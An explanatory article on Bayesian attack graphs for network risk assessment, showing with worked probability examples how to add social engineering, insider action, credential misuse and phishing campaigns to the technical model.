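# Modelling insider actions and social engineering in Bayesian attack graphs

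## What a Bayesian attack graph computes and why people are usually left out

A Bayesian attack graph is a diagram of the steps an intruder could take through a computer network, with a probability for each step. A defender can use these probabilities to calculate the chance that an attacker reaches a particular asset, such as a customer database or an AI model's weights (its learned numbers), and can update that chance when signs of an intrusion appear. The results help the defender decide which weaknesses to fix first.

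Most Bayesian attack graphs contain only machines, network connections and software flaws. But an intruder may not need a software flaw. He can deceive an employee or log in with a stolen password, and sometimes he already works for the organisation. Whether these human steps succeed depends on what a person does. Adding them to the graph is harder than it looks because of how the technical version works and where its numbers come from.

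### Nodes, conditions and tables

Attack graphs date from the 1990s. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, sorts 70 named varieties. All of them consist of nodes joined by lines, usually arrows that show what leads to what. In one design, each node describes the entire network at a given moment, so the number of nodes grows far faster than the network. Bayesian attack graphs use a more compact design in which each node stands for a single condition, such as "the attacker can run programs on the mail server". This design assumes that an attacker never loses a privilege once he has gained it, a simplification called monotonicity. The assumption removes most loops from the graph, and modellers remove the rest because the probability calculation needs a graph without loops.

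*Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, by Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, gives the standard form of the model, extending an earlier proposal by Liu and Man. Every node is either true (the attacker has reached that condition) or false. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing into it. A node has an AND condition if the attacker needs all of its parents, and an OR condition if any one is enough. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because an exploit (a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw) can fail. A Bayesian attack graph adds this chance of failure to an ordinary attack graph, which shows only what is possible.

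Each node therefore carries a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probability for every combination of true and false among its parents.

### A small example

An attacker on the internet targets an office workstation that runs two flawed services, remote desktop and file sharing. An exploit against remote desktop works with probability 0.3, and one against file sharing works with probability 0.2. Either one gives the attacker the workstation. The attacker fails only if both exploits fail, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so he succeeds with probability 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. This rule, one minus the product of the chances of failure, is called the noisy-OR. A plain OR would make the compromise certain as soon as one parent is true, whereas the noisy-OR includes the chance that the exploit does not work, which is the "noise".

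The workstation's table looks like this:

| Attacker can reach remote desktop | Attacker can reach file sharing | Probability that he gains the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.44 |
| yes | no | 0.30 |
| no | yes | 0.20 |
| no | no | 0 |

If the attacker needed both exploits, the node would have an AND condition. The top row would then be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the other rows would be zero.

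From the workstation, the attacker can reach a server using an exploit that works half the time. The server's table gives a probability of 0.5 if he holds the workstation and 0 if he does not. With both services open to the internet, his chance of reaching the server is 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. This is the server's unconditional probability, so called because it accounts for the possible outcomes of the earlier steps.

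The same graph can also be used to infer causes from evidence. Suppose investigators establish that the attacker controls the workstation. To estimate which exploit he used, the modeller gives each exploit its own node, which leaves the other results unchanged. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the remote desktop exploit succeeded is then 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68, up from 0.3. For the file-sharing exploit it is 0.2 / 0.44, or about 0.45. The two figures add up to more than one because both exploits may have worked. If a log then proves that the file-sharing exploit worked, the chance for remote desktop drops back to 0.3, because the file-sharing exploit already explains the break-in. Knowing that the attacker controls the workstation also raises the probability that the server is compromised from 0.22 to 0.5.

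Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if the exploits succeed or fail independently. If anyone skilled enough to exploit file sharing can also exploit remote desktop, the chance of losing the workstation is 0.3, not 0.44. With an AND condition, assuming independence underestimates the risk, and the error is proportionally larger. The chance that both exploits work is 0.2, more than three times the 0.06 that multiplication gives.

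Poolsappasit and colleagues illustrate both directions on a file server with two flawed programs. They start from the administrator's own belief that there is a 0.7 chance a remote attacker is active, and calculate a 0.61 chance that the attacker takes over the server. When the administrator then detects a takeover, the probability for one of the two routes rises from 0.49 to 0.81.

Larger graphs rely on the same ideas but need more efficient calculation. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) reports that a table of every combination of true and false for only 40 nodes would take up 8,192 gigabytes. The paper's preferred method groups the nodes into clusters and passes partial results between them. It solved the graph of a small company's network in under 0.05 seconds on a desktop computer.

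### Where the numbers come from

Software can generate these graphs automatically. A vulnerability scanner such as OpenVAS or Nessus lists the known flaws it finds on a network's machines, and a graph generator combines that list with a map of which machines can connect to which. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021) note in *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* that most of the literature uses a generator named MulVAL. Its designers, Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, explain in *MulVAL* that they wanted it to take in formal descriptions of flaws directly from the bug-reporting community.

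The probabilities usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates flaws on a scale from 0 to 10. Part of the rating measures how hard the flaw is to exploit, with separate scores for how far away the attacker can be, how complicated the attack is, and how many times the attacker must log in first. Poolsappasit and colleagues multiply these three scores together and double the result. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) lists the scores for a flaw in the antivirus program NOD32 as 0.395, 0.35 and 0.704, which gives a success probability of about 0.19 under this rule.

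These numbers are less reliable than they look. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that CVSS does not measure the probability of a successful exploit and that researchers use it because they have nothing better. Different ways of converting the scores to probabilities also give different results. A flaw in the Apache web server that Singhal and Ou discuss has an exploitability score of 4.9. Muñoz-González and colleagues divide such scores by ten, which would give 0.49. Singhal and Ou convert only the complexity rating and get 0.2.

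The software scores already include some human behaviour. The NOD32 flaw is rated highly complex because the attacker has to wait for another user to scan an overlong directory path, or persuade them to. The CVSS score treats that user's cooperation as part of the exploit's difficulty, so nobody can examine it separately.

### The stated exclusion

Muñoz-González and colleagues list five assumptions before they build their model, and they describe these as common in the literature. One is "We do not consider zero-day vulnerabilities, social engineering attacks and insider attacks." A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about, and social engineering is deceiving people to gain access. In their example of a small company, the attacker starts either on the internet or on the visitors' wireless network, and no employee is disloyal.

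People are usually left out of Bayesian attack graphs for mostly practical reasons. A scanner can list software flaws, and public databases score their severity from 0 to 10, but no equivalent list or score exists for employees who would read out a password over the telephone.

The missing arrows are easy to draw, but it is hard to assign them probabilities. In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) remark that one extra path into each condition would be enough to represent deception or an insider. They found no way to put a probability on that path other than asking the network administrator for a subjective estimate. In the example above, suppose the same attacker could also reach the server by telephoning its administrator under a false pretext. If the call works with probability 0.02, the probability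 that the attacker reaches the server rises from 0.22 to 0.24. If the call works with probability 0.2, it rises to 0.38. The diagram is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the probability assigned to the call, which no scanner supplies.

Some attack graphs do include people. Beckers and co-authors have combined social and technical steps in one graph, and one of Singhal and Ou's examples includes a secretary. An attacker wants to exploit a flaw in the web browser on a company workstation, which requires the secretary to visit a malicious page. MulVAL represents such a user with the condition "inCompetent(secretary)". The visit has probability 0.8, and the exploit works with probability 0.9 once she has opened the page. This route alone therefore gives the attacker the workstation with probability 0.72, compared with 0.2 for the direct attack on the company's web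 server. Singhal and Ou offer no evidence for the 0.8. Whoever runs the tool has to provide it, and Singhal and Ou suggest deriving it from a multiple-choice survey in which the system administrator says how likely users are to visit a malicious site.

That guess matters a good deal. Matthews and colleagues analysed much the same network and measured how much the attacker's chance of reaching the database changes when a given input switches from false to true. Of the five inputs they tabulate, the flaw in the database server had the largest effect, a difference of 0.78. The visit to a malicious website, which has no public score, was second at 0.44, ahead of the rule that lets workstations connect to the database (0.35).

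Muñoz-González and colleagues argue in the 2016 paper that the errors of their approximate method and of CVSS matter less because administrators use the results to rank threats. This is a fair argument for errors in the probability of a step that is in the graph, but not for a missing step, because leaving a path out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. In one of their examples, an alarm on the mail server puts the risk to the database at 84.8%, and patching the flaw between the two machines cuts it to 24.2%. The patch would do nothing against a database administrator who copies the records, so 24.2% is too low, by an unknown amount, as an estimate of the total risk.

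### Three ways in which people upset the model

The three kinds of human step are deception, the misuse of logins, and insider action, in which a person with authorised access uses it against the organisation's interest. These steps are hard to model partly because numbers are missing and partly because each kind conflicts with an assumption of the technical model.

In the 2015 model, success in one place does not affect the chance of success elsewhere, and each chance is constant over time. Neither assumption holds when an attacker uses the same lure, meaning a deceptive message, call or pretext, on a whole department. Colleagues with the same training and habits tend to fall for the same lure, and one employee who recognises it can warn everyone else within minutes. The small-company example also merges all similar users into one node because their machines are equally useful to the attacker.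 This is reasonable enough for a software flaw, but the number of people who receive a lure matters because the attacker may need to fool only one of them.

When someone uses a stolen or shared login, the system accepts a valid credential (a password, session token or hardware key) as its designers intended, so a scanner has no flaw to report and the administrator has nothing to patch. The assumption that steps are independent also fails, often badly. If the workstation and the server in the earlier example accept the same administrator's password, and the attacker picks it up on the workstation, the second step works almost every time. This raises the server's probability of compromise from 0.22 towards 0.44. Monotonicity fails as well, because a password reset can remove access the attacker already had.

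Muñoz-González and colleagues start every path from a node that represents an outsider in full control of his own machine, and they fix its probability at 1. This doesn't fit an insider, who starts further along, possibly at the asset itself. Moving the starting point is simple, and Wachter does it in the survey's running example, "the malicious insider", where the attacker begins with an ordinary user's access to one of three machines and works his way to the last. Such a graph represents the insider's position, with his decision to turn against his employer taken as given.

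For an insider, though, the main uncertainty is whether they try at all. Someone with permission to copy a file will nearly always manage to copy it, so the success probability (the chance that a step works once somebody tries it) is close to 1. The risk therefore depends mostly on the attempt probability, the chance that anyone tries within the period in question. The technical example leaves this out, since 0.22 is the chance that an attacker who tries will reach the server. That figure can't be combined directly with, say, a 2% chance per year that an insider steals from the server, because the 2% already includes the chance that the insider tries. If the chance that an outsider tries in a given year is 0.5, the chance that one reaches the server that year is 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11, and the chance that at least one of the two routes succeeds is about 0.13.

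Muñoz-González and colleagues argue against putting such uncertainty into the starting node. When they set its probability to 0.7 and then supplied evidence that one machine had been compromised, the probabilities of all the other nodes rose, including one on a path for which there was no new evidence, which they regard as misleading. For a network that outsiders probe constantly, fixing the node at 1 is sensible. But the defender does not know whether there is an insider, so evidence that an employee has copied one confidential file without a reason should raise the estimated risk to the other files he can open, even if nobody has yet seen him touch them.

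## Adding people, communication channels and logins to the graph

A Bayesian attack graph represents a human step in the same form as a software exploit, with preconditions that the attacker must meet before trying it and postconditions that he gains if it works. No scanner lists these for a human step, so the modeller has to work out whom the attacker acts on, which channel he uses, what he must already have and what he gets.

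In the earlier example, the attacker telephones the server's administrator under a false pretext to get her password. He needs her number and a believable story, for which he may first have to learn a colleague's name. We add a node to the graph, "the attacker holds the administrator's password", with the number and the story as its parents under an AND condition. The server stays a separate node, because the password is useless to an attacker who cannot reach the login page.

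Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give a fuller checklist in *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity*. They collected 350 terms from more than 450 studies and settled on 11 core concepts, including the attacker's motivation, the medium, the target, the human weakness exploited and the consequence. In an attack graph, the target, medium and consequence belong in the node's definition. The motivation mostly affects whether anyone tries the step, and the weakness affects whether it works.

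### Attempt and success

The modeller should estimate the attempt probability and the success probability separately. The attempt probability covers a stated period, such as a year. The success probability applies to each attempt rather than to a period, so the modeller needs to define an attempt, which might be one message, one call or a month of calls to the same person.

Attempt probabilities vary widely among human steps. An email costs almost nothing to send, while walking into an office carries a risk of arrest.

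Multiplying the probability of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds gives the chance that the step works within the period, provided the attacker tries no more than once. Suppose attackers telephone the administrator three times a year on average, at random times, and each call works with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one call works in a year is 1 − e^(−3 × 0.1), about 0.26. Multiplying the chance of at least one call, 1 − e⁻³ or 0.95, by 0.1 gives only 0.095, because it ignores the chance that later calls succeed. The 0.26 figure assumes that the calls are independent, but an administrator who has just seen through one pretext will probably be more suspicious of the next.

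### From access lists to attack patterns

In *Analysis of Social Engineering Threats with Attack Graphs*, Beckers, Krautsevich and Yautsiukhin (2015) derive the human steps in an attack graph from access control lists, which most organisations already keep. Each entry in a list names a subject (who), an object (such as a computer, file or database) and an operation the subject may perform on that object. They use three operations: "read" means seeing information, "write" means using what is there (for example, running an installed program), and "modify" means changing how the object behaves (for example, installing a new program).

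They extend these lists in two ways. First, they treat communication channels as objects, so an entry can record that an employee may read from and write to the company's email. Entry to the building, the internal network and the internet also count as channels. Second, they treat machines as subjects, because a workstation can use a network just as a person can.

A company's own lists will not include channels it does not run, such as social networks and forums, where an attacker may first approach an employee. *Social Engineering Threat Assessment Using a Multi-Layered Graph-Based Model* represents these outside channels explicitly. In the method of Beckers and colleagues, the analyst would have to add them by hand.

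The second step lists what the attacker might gain. Beckers and colleagues assume that he could, in principle, obtain any permission that anyone in the organisation holds. They define a privilege as a credential together with a channel through which to use it. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing her computer password does not have the privilege until he can reach that computer over the network or get into the room. In a Bayesian attack graph, the privilege becomes an AND condition with the credential and the channel as parents. Separating them also helps the defender, since a password reset removes the credential and a firewall rule removes the channel.

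In the third step, the analyst applies attack patterns. Each pattern is a template with blanks for the person, the machine and the channel, plus a list of preconditions and postconditions. Beckers and colleagues cover five attacks:

- phishing, in which the attacker poses as someone trustworthy
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen from nearby
- dumpster diving, or searching the rubbish for documents
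- reverse social engineering, in which the attacker causes a problem and then offers to fix it
- baiting, in which he leaves an infected USB stick for someone to find

They left out attacks through websites that employees are likely to visit, because they could not express "likely to be of interest" as a precondition. The list therefore includes only attacks that fit the format, which may not be the most common ones. In their table of attacks, they also treat telephone, email, fax and face-to-face contact as a single kind of channel, although an attacker on the telephone is much harder to catch than one in the lobby.

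Baiting is the pattern worked out in detail. The attacker must be able to enter the building where the victim works and must have a network connection to the victim's computer. The victim must be able to enter the same building and must have "modify" permission on the computer, because the malicious program has to install itself. If the bait works, the attacker can do everything the victim can do within that access list. These preconditions suggest a defence, because the pattern no longer applies to an operator who cannot install programs.

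A program can fill in the blanks by checking every combination of person, machine and channel against the lists. In the example below, it finds two ways to bait the operator, who can modify one computer, and five to bait the administrator, who can modify three.

The fourth step combines these actions with the software exploits from a scanner. The graph has an arrow wherever the attacker meets an action's preconditions and the action would give him at least one new privilege. Each node is the full set of privileges the attacker holds at that moment, not a single condition. The last two steps rank the attack paths and choose countermeasures.

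### A worked example

An electricity supplier keeps customers' meter readings in a database on a server. An operator processes them from a workstation, and an administrator manages the machines from a laptop. Nobody properly guards the entrance to the building. The attacker wants to alter the readings to avoid paying for his electricity, and he starts with access to the internet and to the building.

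He can take over the workstation through a flaw in the web browser or by baiting the operator. From the workstation, he can exploit a flaw in the server and then another in the database. Alternatively, he can use reverse social engineering. He disables the operator's access to the database and then, posing as the administrator, emails to ask for her login "to solve the issue". Beckers and colleagues give these steps the following probabilities:

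| Step | Chance that it works | Chance that the attacker is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Baiting | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Server exploit | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Database exploit | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Reverse social engineering | 0.80 | 0.10 |

They assume that success is worth $10,000 to the attacker and that capture costs him $20,000. His expected profit on a path is the gain times the chance that every step works, minus the loss times the chance that he is caught at least once. For the browser exploit followed by the emailed request, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the chance of capture is 1 − 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.172. The profit, in thousands of dollars, is 5.6 − 3.44 = 2.16. Repeating this for each path gives:

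| Path | Chance of success | Profit (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Browser exploit, server exploit, database exploit | 0.21 | −1.47 |
| Browser exploit, reverse social engineering | 0.56 | 2.16 |
| Baiting, reverse social engineering | 0.32 | −2.40 |
| Baiting, server exploit, database exploit | 0.12 | −4.51 |

Beckers and colleagues give slightly different figures for two of these, 2.1 and −4.56. Their commentary also mislabels the best path as purely social engineering, when it is the mixed path, the only one profitable for the attacker. They conclude that the defender should prioritise the emailed request, and suggest training the operator to become suspicious and ask for a security check.

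The profit formula wrongly includes the risk of capture at steps the attacker never reaches. For example, if the browser exploit fails, he has no workstation from which to cut off the operator's access. If we count only the steps he reaches, and assume he can be caught only at a step that fails, the mixed path's profit rises to about 2.6 and the order of the four paths stays the same. The result depends more on how likely the emailed request is to succeed. If the request worked less than about 49% of the time, the mixed path would lose money too under the original formula, and a rational attacker would leave this supplier alone.

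The ranking therefore predicts what an attacker would choose to do. It is relevant to the attempt probability, although Beckers and colleagues do not convert it into a probability.

### The same example with noisy-OR

To turn this into a Bayesian attack graph, the modeller gives each privilege its own node instead of using sets of privileges. The attacker gains the workstation if either the browser exploit or the bait works, which has probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82. From the workstation, the two exploits in sequence reach the database with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the emailed request reaches it with probability 0.8. At least one of these routes works with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. The overall chance of reaching the database is 0.82 × 0.86, or about 0.71. With the technical steps alone, the chance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

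The four complete paths in the table share steps, so they do not succeed or fail independently. Applying noisy-OR to them gives 0.79, which is too high.

Leaving out the human steps also distorts the value of each defence:

| Change | Technical steps only | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Patch the browser | 0 | 0.34 |
| Patch the server | 0 | 0.66 |
| Stop the baiting | 0.21 | 0.60 |
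| Halve the success of the emailed request | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Stop the emailed request | 0.21 | 0.25 |

An analyst using only the technical graph would patch the server and report the database safe. With the human steps included, the patch lowers the risk only from 0.71 to 0.66. Stopping the emailed request lowers the risk most, which matches the priority Beckers and colleagues reached through the profit calculation.

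The 0.71 depends on the strong assumptions that the attacker tries every step and never gets caught. An attacker who followed the profit calculation would use only the mixed path and succeed with probability 0.56. If he always tried the exploits but baited the operator with probability 0.1 and sent the email with probability 0.5, his probability of success would be 0.41.

These probabilities all assume that someone attacks the supplier, so they are not annual risks. If the chance of such an attack in a given year is 0.1, the 0.71 becomes about 0.07. The 0.1 belongs in one node at the start of the graph. Attaching it to every step would give 0.009, which is too low because it assumes that an attacker who already controls the workstation will probably stop there.

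The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, although both human steps depend on the same operator. Someone who plugs in a stray USB stick may also be more willing to email a password. Suppose half of all operators are careless. They plug in the stick with probability 0.7 and always answer the email, while the others do so with probabilities 0.1 and 0.6. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.8, but the chance that baiting and the email both work rises from 0.32 to 0.38. The overall risk rises only from 0.71 to 0.72, because the browser exploit usually compromises the workstation anyway. The dependence would matter more in an organisation with well-patched software.

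The more serious problem is that Beckers and colleagues assume the five success probabilities for illustration and give no measurements to support them. The example shows how much human steps could matter, but it isn't evidence of their effect at any real company.

### One careless user or many people

The supplier has only two employees in the model, so each can have their own steps. For a company with thousands of staff, the modeller has to decide how many people each node should represent.

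MulVAL, the widely used attack graph generator, models people and logins the most coarsely. In the original 2005 version by Ou and colleagues, administrators entered by hand which user has an account on which machine. The rule for attacks on client software, such as a web browser, had no condition on the user, so an attacker could take over the machine whenever the program had the right kind of flaw, as though someone would always open the malicious page. Another rule gave an attacker who could alter a user's files all of that user's privileges, because the user might run an altered program. Both rules implicitly give the user's action a probability of 1.

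Later versions include the "incompetent" condition that appeared in the secretary example. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user has an account on a server that accepts logins from the internet. Once the administrator marks the user as incompetent, one rule gives the attacker the user's credentials. A second rule lets the attacker into the user's accounts on any machine the attacker can reach. This matches the definition of a privilege as a credential plus a channel. However, the graph does not record how the attacker obtained the credentials, so a defender cannot tell whether to filter email or train the help desk.

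The same label also covers two different mistakes, visiting a malicious page in the secretary's case and losing a password here. If a single fact with probability 0.8 is used in both routes, the two mistakes happen together or not at all. Assuming every other step succeeds, the attacker then gets in with probability 0.8. If the mistakes were independent and each had probability 0.8, his chance of getting in would be 0.96.

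Researchers have done little to refine how MulVAL models users' actions. Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications that mention MulVAL, of which 21 define new attack rules. Judging by the subjects they list, which include cloud computing and 3D printers, only the work on infected USB sticks directly concerns a user's action, and it adds a single rule. MulVAL also doesn't supply probabilities for people's actions, whereas CySeMoL, another modelling tool, has built-in quantitative relations between attacks and defences.

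A modeller who wants more detail can use a node for each team, role or person. Each choice has a cost:

| One node represents | What the modeller must supply | What the node hides |
|---|---|---|
| A careless user | One probability | Who makes the mistake, through which channel, and what they can access |
| A team | The number of members and a probability for the team | Differences in access within the team |
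| A role | The role's permissions and the number of people who hold it | Which person made the mistake, and differences between people |
| A person | An up-to-date staff list and a probability for each person | The effect of one lure on many colleagues, unless a shared cause links them |

Suppose the electricity supplier had four operators and one administrator. Each operator falls for the bait with probability 0.4 and the administrator with probability 0.1. If they act independently, at least one operator falls for it with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87, and at least one of the five employees does so with probability 0.88. If a single careless-user node had the administrator's permissions, the graph would overstate the chance of losing them as 0.88 instead of 0.10. If the node had only an operator's permissions, the graph would omit the attack route through the administrator. Using a separate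 node for each role, with probabilities 0.87 for operators and 0.10 for the administrator, avoids both errors.

Merging the four operators into one role node does not change the result of this calculation, because they have the same permissions and the attacker needs only one of them. Separate nodes become useful when there is evidence about a particular operator. If one operator's account starts copying files at night, a node for each person lets the model raise the risk to her private folders without changing the risk to her colleagues', whereas a role node can only show that some operator may have fallen for the bait.

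The main drawback of person nodes is that their probabilities are hard to estimate. A node with ten people as its parents has a full conditional probability table of 1,024 rows, which noisy-OR reduces to ten numbers. Choosing a meaningful number for each person is harder, and a modeller who gives everyone the same 0.4 has added ten nodes without showing how the people differ. A sensible compromise is to start with roles and give a separate node to anyone whose access is unusual, such as the only person who can change the backups.

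The graph needs person nodes when an attacker uses one employee to deceive another. *Employees' Social Graph Analysis*, a 2019 conference paper, looks for the most probable and most costly routes by which such an attack spreads through a company, starting from estimated probabilities of a direct attack. An attack that can spread in both directions creates a loop in a Bayesian attack graph, because Anna's hijacked account can deceive Ben and Ben's can deceive Anna. The modeller can break the loop by giving each person two nodes, one for being deceived directly by the outsider and one for being compromised by any route, with arrows only from the first kind to the second. If the outsider deceives each of them with probability 0.1, and a message from a hijacked colleague works with probability 0.5, the chance that Anna's account is compromised is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.145. With more than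 two people, a chain can pass through several colleagues, and the modeller needs another layer of nodes for each further link.

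## Modelling a phishing campaign against many employees

In a phishing campaign, an attacker sends the same lure to many employees, and one stolen login may be enough. The modeller can estimate the chance that the lure works on one person and then combine these probabilities across recipients with noisy-OR. However, noisy-OR assumes that recipients respond independently, which is wrong when they all get the same message through the same mail filter.

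### One message to one person

The attacker emails a link to a fake login page. He gets a working login only if four events happen in turn. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the events above it.

| Event | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The message passes the mail filter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The recipient follows the link | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| She enters her login | 0.5 | 0.025 |
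| The login proves usable | 0.8 | 0.02 |

The last event, a successful login, can fail to occur if the employee mistyped her password or the system also requires a code from her phone. The graph needs further nodes to represent what a successful login gives access to.

The 0.10 applies to people who received the message. A company that measures click rates in its own exercises therefore has to check whether it divided by messages delivered or messages sent. With the filter switched on, dividing by messages sent would give 0.05, which already includes the filter's effect. Multiplying by the filter's 0.5 again would wrongly halve the final answer to 0.01.

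The modeller can draw the chain as four nodes or combine them into one node with probability 0.02. Four nodes are useful when the defender keeps logs. If the mail log shows that the message reached an employee, the chance that she has lost a working login rises from 0.02 to 0.04. If the web log shows that she followed the link, it rises to 0.4.

*Method for Assessing the Risk of User Compromise* (Lehominova, Zaporozhchenko and colleagues, 2026) divides the attempt differently. The message must arrive, the employee must interact with it and miss the deception while doing so, and the technical defences must fail to block the attack. The paper calculates these four probabilities from scores for the employee's resistance to manipulation, the organisation's procedures, its technical protection and the stability of the outside world, including political tension and disinformation. For the first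 user in its table, the result is 0.65 × 0.52 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 0.17. The printed values for other users range from 0.12 to 0.58.

The scores come from questionnaires, audits and expert judgement. Lehominova and colleagues tried the method on 83 users. This shows that a company can carry it out, but not that the probabilities are right. The probabilities look high for a single message. If the first ten users in the table all received one and responded independently, there would be a 0.98 probability that at least one would fall for it.

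### One message to a hundred people

If the attacker sends the message from the first example to 100 employees and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses a working login is 1 − 0.98^100, or 0.87.

But some lures are much more convincing than others, and all 100 people see the same one. The modeller can account for this by treating 0.02 as the average success rate over lures of different quality. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and Beta(1,49) has an average of 0.02. Under this distribution, half of the lures work on fewer than 1.4% of recipients, and one in ten works on more than 4.6%. If a lure works on a fraction q of people, all n recipients escape with probability (1 − q)^n. Averaging this over the distribution gives 49/(49 + n), so at least one person falls for the lure with probability n/(n + 49).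 For 100 recipients that is 100/149, about 0.67.

The filter may also treat every copy alike, since each has the same text and sender. If it lets the message through, each recipient loses a working login with probability 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. If it blocks the message, no logins are stolen, so the chance of at least one stolen login is 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^100), about 0.49.

| Recipients | Independent responses | Shared lure quality | Filter passes or blocks all copies |
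|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For 100 recipients, all three methods give an average of two stolen logins per campaign, but they spread those logins differently across campaigns. With the all-or-nothing filter, the filter blocks half of the campaigns, and the other half yield four logins on average. Independence spreads the same total more evenly, so fewer campaigns yield none. If both the filter and the lure quality are shared, with lure quality following Beta(1,24) once the message is through, the probability that a campaign steals at least one login falls to about 0.40.

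Shared conditions help the attacker when he needs to deceive two particular people rather than any one person. If their responses are independent, he deceives both with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Either kind of sharing roughly doubles this to 0.0008.

The choice of method also changes which defence looks best, and an analyst who assumed independence would undervalue a better filter. Under independence, halving either the share of messages that pass the filter or the share of people who click lowers the risk from 0.87 to 0.63. With the all-or-nothing filter, halving the chance that the message gets through lowers the risk from 0.49 to 0.25, but halving the share of people who click lowers it only to 0.43.

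Differences between employees do not have the same effect as a condition they all share. Suppose each employee independently has a one in ten chance of being gullible, and that a lure takes a login from a gullible person with probability 0.2 and never from anyone else. Each employee's overall chance of losing a login is still 0.02, so the chance that a single lure sent to all 100 takes at least one login stays at 0.87. If the company knows that exactly ten of the 100 are gullible, that chance is 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89.

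These differences do matter when the attacker sends many lures, because the same people keep falling for them. After ten independent lures, a model in which everyone is alike predicts that about 18 of the 100 employees will have lost a login at least once. A model with ten gullible employees predicts about nine. Gullibility can also be shared. If the modeller does not know whether a whole department missed its training, that uncertainty applies to everyone in it at once.

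The modeller can represent a shared condition by adding a node with an arrow to every recipient. A single true-or-false node can be enough. Suppose one lure in ten is strong and works on each recipient with probability 0.11, and the rest work with probability 0.01. The average is still 0.02, and the chance that at least one of 100 people falls for the lure is 0.67, as with the Beta distribution. But for 1,000 people the two-state node gives almost 1, against 0.95 for the Beta distribution.

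The shared node also lets evidence about one person change the estimate for another. If investigators learn that one employee lost her login, they can infer that the lure is probably better than average. Under the Beta(1,49) assumption, each colleague's chance of losing a login then rises from 0.02 to 2/51, or 0.039. In a model with independent recipients, her loss would not change her colleagues' risk.

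### Employees who report the message

An employee who recognises the message can report it, and the security team can then delete the other copies. Lehominova and colleagues give each employee a fixed probability of recognising the message, and in their model recognition protects only that employee. A report also protects employees who have not yet read the message, so its value depends on when it arrives.

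A simple model treats the campaign as a race between the first click and the first report. Suppose clicks arrive at a constant rate of c per hour and reports at r per hour, independently of each other. The probability that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(c + r)t). Whenever the first event comes, it is a click with probability c/(c + r). With four clicks and two reports an hour, this probability is 4/6, or about 0.67.

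In the first example, only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of clicks give the attacker a usable login, so usable logins arrive at 1.6 an hour and he gets one before the first report with probability 1.6/3.6, or 0.44. The security team also needs time to act. If it takes half an hour to delete the message after the first report, the attacker fails only if he gets no usable login before the report or in the half hour after it. The probability of this is (2/3.6) × e^(−0.5 × 1.6), or 0.25, so he succeeds with probability 0.75. Halving the delay to 15 minutes would lower that to 0.63.

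The formula c/(c + r) fails in several situations:

- **The campaign is small.** The formula assumes that somebody will eventually click or report. If only one person receives the message, most likely nothing happens at all. The race would still give the attacker a 0.44 chance of a usable login, when the true figure is at most 0.02.
- **Clicks and reports follow different timetables.** People read most of their email soon after it arrives, so both rates rise and fall. This does no harm as long as the ratio between them stays the same. But if nobody reports anything for the first half hour while clicks come in at four an hour, a click comes first with probability 0.95 instead of 0.67.
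- **The lure affects both rates.** A convincing message gets more clicks and fewer reports. Suppose half of all lures bring seven clicks and one report an hour, and the other half bring one click and three reports. The average rates are still four and two, but a click comes first with probability 0.56.

Reporting a phishing email after a password has been stolen can still be useful, because the company can reset the password before the attacker uses it. This possible reset belongs in a later node of the graph.

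### Deception that spreads between colleagues

Once an attacker controls an employee's account, he can write to her coworkers from it. According to Lehominova and colleagues, this helps him because he can read earlier conversations and imitate her style, his messages come from a genuine company address, and companies do not always filter internal messages as strictly as external ones.

Spread matters most when the attacker needs one particular person. Suppose he wants the database administrator's login, and the original message captures it with probability 0.02. She has ten close colleagues, each of whom loses a login to the same message with probability 0.02, and a message from a hijacked colleague deceives her with probability 0.3. If these events are independent, her chance of compromise is 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.3)^10, about 0.08. If the 0.3 were 0.1, her chance would be about 0.04,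 and if it were 0.4, about 0.10. The result depends heavily on the probability on the arrow between two colleagues, and researchers have tried several ways to estimate that probability.

#### Channels as layers

In *Multi-layered graph-based model for social engineering vulnerability assessment*, Jaafor and Birregah (2015) represent channels such as work email, private email and social networks as separate layers of one graph. They aim to assess both the likelihood and the cost of a successful breach.

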